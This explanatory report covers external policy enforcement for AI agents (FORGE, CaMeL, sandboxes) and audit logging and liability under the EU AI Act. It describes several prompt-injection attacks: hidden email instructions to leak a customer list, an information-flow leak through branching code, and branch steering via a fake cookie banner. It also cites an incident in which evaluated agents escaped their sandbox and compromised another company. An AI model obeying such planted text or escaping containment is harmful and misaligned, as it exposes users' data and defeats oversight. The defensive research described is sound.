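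Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a newer system called FORGE, whose rules can also depend on what happened earlier. In Datalog, the language FORGE uses, a version of the refund rule might be:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), PaidTo(a, c), not Verified(c).
```

This blocks action `a` if it is a refund to customer `c` and there is no record that `c` has passed verification. FORGE also records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A rule can therefore block an email to an outside address if it depends on both untrusted text and secret data, even when several steps separate the email from those sources.

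| Test | Rules in the prompt only | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets sent to an attacker, 5 attempts | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised database queries, 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer requests completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer requests completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

In the database test, agents researching drug safety needed a supervisor's approval before querying US government records. FORGE blocked 40 attempts to query without approval. The agents then got approval and tried again. All 15 runs reached the right conclusion, as they had without FORGE, but the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

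The τ²-bench airline and retail tests are the best comparison between a requested rule and an enforced one. Both versions of the agent had the full company policy in the prompt, but only one also had the software checks. A check usually took less than a millisecond. The effect on task success varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5% with the checks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

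Other studies also disagree about whether such checks improve task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking wrong actions could raise it, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the checks it tested on τ²-bench. Developers should probably add such checks to prevent particular actions, without relying on them to improve task success.

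A developer could instead have a second model check each action, but this is slower. *NOMOS* reimplemented one such system and found that it made airline conversations take 74% longer on average, whereas the paper's own program checked each action in microseconds.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action their rules forbid will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts FORGE receives are accurate. An agent that opens a raw network connection would break the first condition. The second is harder to meet when a rule depends on conversation. For example, one airline rule depends on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so it can be applied wrongly if the software misreads that reason.

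### CaMeL and untrusted text

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. CaMeL limits what those instructions can make the agent do, whereas many other defences try to detect them.

It uses two models, as Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, without seeing any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but can't use tools. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the order named in a customer's latest email. The plan might be:

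```
email = latest_email(customer)
order = extract(email, "order number")
refund(order)
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's customer list to an outsider, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no step that sends the list and the model that wrote the plan never reads the email.

The email could still name someone else's order. Fixing the plan protects the choice of steps, but not the data those steps use. CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may receive it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from the value. Before the refund runs, CaMeL can check the labels against a policy and, because `order` came from an untrusted email, block the refund or ask the employee to confirm it.

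Singh and Srinivasa (2026) report in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, while an undefended agent solved 84%. Tallam and Miller cite an earlier figure of 67% for CaMeL. The drop can be much larger on particular tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks.

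Palumbo and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an old model. In every version of the agent, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which already helps against injection. They then added one further defence at a time.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
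| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the allowed tools from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on each action's source and purpose | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict labels on all data | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The strict version refuses any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the context, so it also blocks much of the legitimate work. The finer rules nearly doubled the number of completed tasks while letting through only slightly more attacks. Selecting the tools beforehand stopped most of the attacks and blocked less legitimate work, but an attacker can still misuse a tool that the task needs.

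Label tracking can also go wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL that follows this pattern:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so it still treats `rich` as public and allows the email. The email reveals that the balance is high, which the labels were meant to keep secret. An attacker would first have to get code like this into the plan, which CaMeL makes difficult by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. But the labels are supposed to protect the data even if the plan is bad.

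Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked security theorems. Its verified program is also the harness that calls the model. On the banking tasks, their agent with enforcement always on did about as well as CaMeL did without its policy checks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Fixing a plan in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes every branch before it sees anything on the screen, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. These plans contained about 40 conditional branches on average, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

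An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but may be able to influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because the plan included closing cookie banners. CaMeL's policies offer less protection here than they do for refunds, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a banner or open a malicious site.

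### What a rule leaves out

Developers can enforce only the conditions they thought to write down. The refund rule sets no limit on the amount, so the agent could verify a customer correctly and then refund $500 on a $50 order. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness," and a deterministic check will repeat its author's mistake every time it runs.

Translating a written policy into rules can introduce further mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues can use a language model for the translation, but the model may drop a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. A person still has to resolve any ambiguity in the original text.

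A check also needs access to the relevant facts. One that reads only tool calls may detect that the agent is running a script but not what the script does. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system and tracks earlier events, which it needs for rules such as "run tests before commit." On test runs built from 38 rules in software projects, it detected 77.2% of violations, while three systems that checked individual tool calls detected 34% to 40%.

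Actions that are allowed individually can cause harm together. If only refunds above $50 need an employee's approval, an agent could issue ten refunds of $45 without one. To prevent this, the software has to limit the total as well as each refund.

Singh and Srinivasa studied a small coding agent that had to upload status reports. In the attacks, the project files contained instructions to include a secret in the report. A sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but it also blocked legitimate uploads. The agent completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another.

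They then added a program outside the sandbox to send approved requests. This restored the legitimate uploads, but the program approved requests by destination alone, so it also delivered the secrets. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that permission to contact a service shouldn't count as permission to send it anything.

Checking the content of uploads helped, but a filter for lines from secret files missed two attacks, though it let all the legitimate uploads through. In a small follow-up, a rule that accepted only one exact form of report blocked both attacks but also blocked two harmless reports that were formatted differently. Changing the rule to ignore formatting differences fixed this, but such a rule is practical only when the developer knows what a valid report looks like.

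A person can judge cases that no rule covers, but approvals become less useful as they become routine. Odersky and colleagues note that users tend to ignore frequent confirmation requests. An employee who approves 200 refunds a day, almost all of them fine, may only glance at the bad one. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the agent read public data freely, asking for quick confirmation of some changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for irreversible or external acts such as bank transfers. This leaves fewer requests to review, though someone still has to put each action in the right group.

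### Capabilities in the model, enforcement outside it

In *Agent harness engineering* (2026), Uri Shaket and Mark Vaykhansky of Red Hat argue that capabilities are moving into the model, while permissions, sandboxing and policy must remain in the infrastructure around it. Red Hat sells such infrastructure, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

McAteer (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that engineers delete parts of the harness once models have learned to do what those parts did. But training can also make a harness more useful, as it did for recursive language models.

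The case for keeping enforcement outside the model is stronger. Training can make violations rare but can't rule them out. The shop also needs to change its rules without retraining the model, for example when an employee leaves or the refund limit drops. With a permission check, it can update a record and the change applies to the next request. The check still works if an attacker controls the agent, the situation Odersky and colleagues designed their system to withstand.

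Enforcement outside the model can still fail. Red Hat's article cites a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox, which is itself a form of external enforcement, and compromised another company's systems. The incident supports the call for stronger enforcement. But more capable models may find faults in a sandbox that earlier ones missed, so developers have to keep testing and repairing it.

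The separation also can't be complete. The agents in the drug-safety test finished their work only because they understood why FORGE had blocked them and went to get approval. Likewise, the shop still depends on the model to judge whether a complaint is reasonable, but it can limit losses from bad judgements by capping the refunds the agent may issue without a person's approval.

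## What do records of an agent's steps contribute to audit and legal responsibility?

Records of an agent's steps can establish what the agent did, which rules applied and who could have stopped it, but not that its decision was right. Who is liable for the decision depends on the law. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, but not to record the model's reasoning.

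### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. The agent chats with an applicant, requests a credit report and checks the details against the bank's lending rules. It recommends refusing the loan, and a loan officer confirms the decision. The applicant then complains that the credit report listed someone else's debts.

| What an investigator needs | What it would settle | In the chat transcript? |
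|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the bank has changed the model since | No |
| Exact prompt for each call | What instructions and facts the model received | Only the visible messages |
| Tool results | Whether the credit report was wrong when it arrived | Only what the agent repeated |
| Lending rules in force that day | Whether the refusal followed them | No |
| The officer's approval | Who confirmed the refusal, when, and what they saw | No |
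| Powers to intervene | Who could have corrected or stopped the decision | No |

Neely (2026) writes in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that a dispute over a transaction starts with the question of who authorised it and within what limits, and that many companies can offer only a chat log and the agent's own summary. The summary is weak evidence because the model writes it afterwards.

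If an agent uses a loan officer's login, even a detailed log will show the agent's actions as the officer's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the loan agent and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)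 cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and has no such list for a loan agent. The biometric list includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

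Articles 19 and 26 set the minimum period for keeping logs, although the law firm Taylor Wessing lists it under Article 12. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and Article 26 applies to the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum may be too short for a bank, because a refused applicant might complain after six months.

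Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even a perfect log would not satisfy these duties if the loan officer had no power to reverse a refusal.

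None of these articles requires a record of the model's reasoning. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank could probably explain, without producing a chain of thought, that the applicant's recorded debts exceeded its limit.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 for high-risk work that people and AI share. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs miss. This is a good reason to record approvals and handoffs, but the legal argument is less convincing because Article 12 explicitly requires the names of human reviewers for biometric systems but not for loans.

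### Guidance and regulators elsewhere

US standards work on agent records is voluntary and at an early stage. NIST promises voluntary guidelines in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) seek public comment on how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way and how to tie each action to a human's authorisation. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

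In comments posted by Kotz, two industry coalitions replied that records should clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did. For the loan agent, software can record the officer's instruction and the agent's tool calls, but it can't record the model's intent as directly.

Canadian regulators are asking about the same problem. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that the country's banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

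### From a log to usable evidence

A common format lets investigators combine records from different programs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard, records each operation as a "span" with an identifier, start and end times, and the identifier of the operation that started it. The spans for one loan application form a tree, with the application at the top and the model calls and credit-report request below it. The standard also defines common names for details such as the model used and the number of tokens.

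These conventions advise developers not to record prompts and responses by default, because they may contain sensitive data. The bank's standard trace of the refusal could therefore lack the text the model read. Records can also have gaps where systems connect. Duraphe notes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools and data, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging.

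Even with a complete trace, an investigator must work out which of perhaps hundreds of events supported the refusal. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original trace and links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. In the loan case, it could link "debts exceed the limit" to the credit report and the calculation. The published examples come from data analysis and coding.

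### Protecting a log against alteration

One way to reveal changes to a log is to chain its entries together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is a hash function, and each hash hᵢ covers both the entry and the hash before it. If someone changes entry 40, its hash and every later one will no longer match. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of those hashes. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, which keeps it for comparison.

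The chain shows only whether someone has changed the log since that hash left the bank. It can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded, or show that the credit report was accurate. The harness should also write the log where the agent can't edit it.

### Replaying a decision and running it again

Replaying the record shows the investigator what the model originally returned. A new run may give a different answer, or may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

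An investigator can still learn from new runs. If the model approves the loan in 8 of 20 runs with the same inputs, the original refusal depended partly on chance. If it refuses all 20 times, the true approval rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The investigator could also remove the disputed debts and see whether the refusals stop. These tests show how the system tends to behave, but establishing what happened to this applicant requires the stored record.

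### AgentR

*AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype of an auditable workflow for helping researchers review scientific papers. A fixed program has a model extract six kinds of information from a researcher's abstract, write search queries, and then score candidate papers. The program checks the format of each response and saves the result in a database.

Each project and paper has one of six statuses, such as in progress, completed or failed. If a stage fails, the program can retry it without repeating the earlier ones. A log records the model, stage, token count, cost and duration of every model call. The database also keeps old prices with their dates, so an auditor can recalculate what a past call should have cost.

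Samanta and colleagues report a total cost of 0.24 cents for 72 logged calls. The published average token counts and listed prices imply about 4.4 cents, about 18 times more, and the paper does not explain the difference. A reader who had only the total could not have found this discrepancy.

The test covered only ten active projects and 43 scored papers. Of 130 jobs, 129 finished, and the one that failed was an email notification. Because no model job ended in failure, the test provides little evidence of how well AgentR recovers. Its method for rebuilding jobs after the queue loses its data is only partly finished.

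*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions of auditability: whether people can recover the agent's actions, whether records cover its whole life cycle, whether people can check its actions against policy, whether they can assign responsibility, and whether the evidence is intact. AgentR does best at making actions recoverable. Samanta and colleagues do not list the prompt or the full response among the log's fields, and they describe no protection against someone altering the database. A bank would need all of these, as well as a record of approvals.

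### Privacy, storage and logs that nobody reads

The records that an investigator needs can also cause harm. A full trace of the loan decision contains the applicant's income, debts and messages. When an AgentR user deletes a project, the system hides it but keeps the records, including the names of the project and its papers. Those records help an auditor, but they remain even if the user wants the data erased. The bank could store personal data separately and put only a hash of it in the log, made with a random secret so that nobody can guess the data from the hash. It could then delete the data and the secret without breaking the log's chain, though this would also destroy the evidence.

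The amount of storage needed depends on how the records are designed. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its prompt, saving a full copy of every prompt would mean storing about 10 million tokens. Saving each piece once, with a list of the pieces in each prompt, would take about 200,000.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that organisations struggle to combine logs from separate systems, and that privacy law can prevent them from sharing logs. They also cite a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. In *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question when an agent's activity becomes a record that a regulated firm is legally required to keep.

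Reading a random sample may miss rare errors. If one refusal in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a wrong one. A program that compares the name and address on every credit report with the application would be more likely to catch this particular error, and could do so before the refusal.

A record can also satisfy a requirement even when nobody had a real chance to intervene. Suppose the log shows that the officer confirmed 200 refusals in an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Every decision has a named approver, but the officer could hardly have read the credit reports. NIST warns that such habitual approval undermines the accountability that human approval is supposed to provide.

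### Who answers for the workflow

Explicit control can make it easier to trace a fault to a human choice. If the model chose the steps, the trace might show that it never compared the credit report with the applicant's details, but nobody decided to leave out that check. If a program set the steps, the omission is in the code, which has an author, a date and perhaps a reviewer, and the bank could have found it before the first application arrived.

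This doesn't automatically make the programmer liable. The AI Act places its main duties on the provider and the deployer, which are usually organisations. A bank that builds a loan agent and uses it under its own name is both. If it buys the agent instead, the vendor is normally the provider. But under Article 25, a bank that substantially modifies the system takes over the provider's duties. Rewriting the vendor's control code could count as a substantial modification if the change wasn't planned in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or purpose.

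Leaving control to the model doesn't remove the bank's responsibility either. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes an official at the UK's data protection regulator as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The statement accompanied enquiries into AI developers, not a finding that any had broken the law. Neely also reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks agents carry out for them.

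Missing records can also affect liability. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, courts must presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. The directive applies to harms such as injury and property damage, so it would not help the refused applicant, but it could matter for a medical agent.

*A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms* (Coney) recommends that firms keep a register of which agents may make decisions, who reviews and approves their output, and how the firm documents those decisions. For the loan agent, the register should also name whoever wrote the lending workflow and set the officer's workload. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little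 control over. A log that names only the officer who clicked "confirm" could put that officer in this position.
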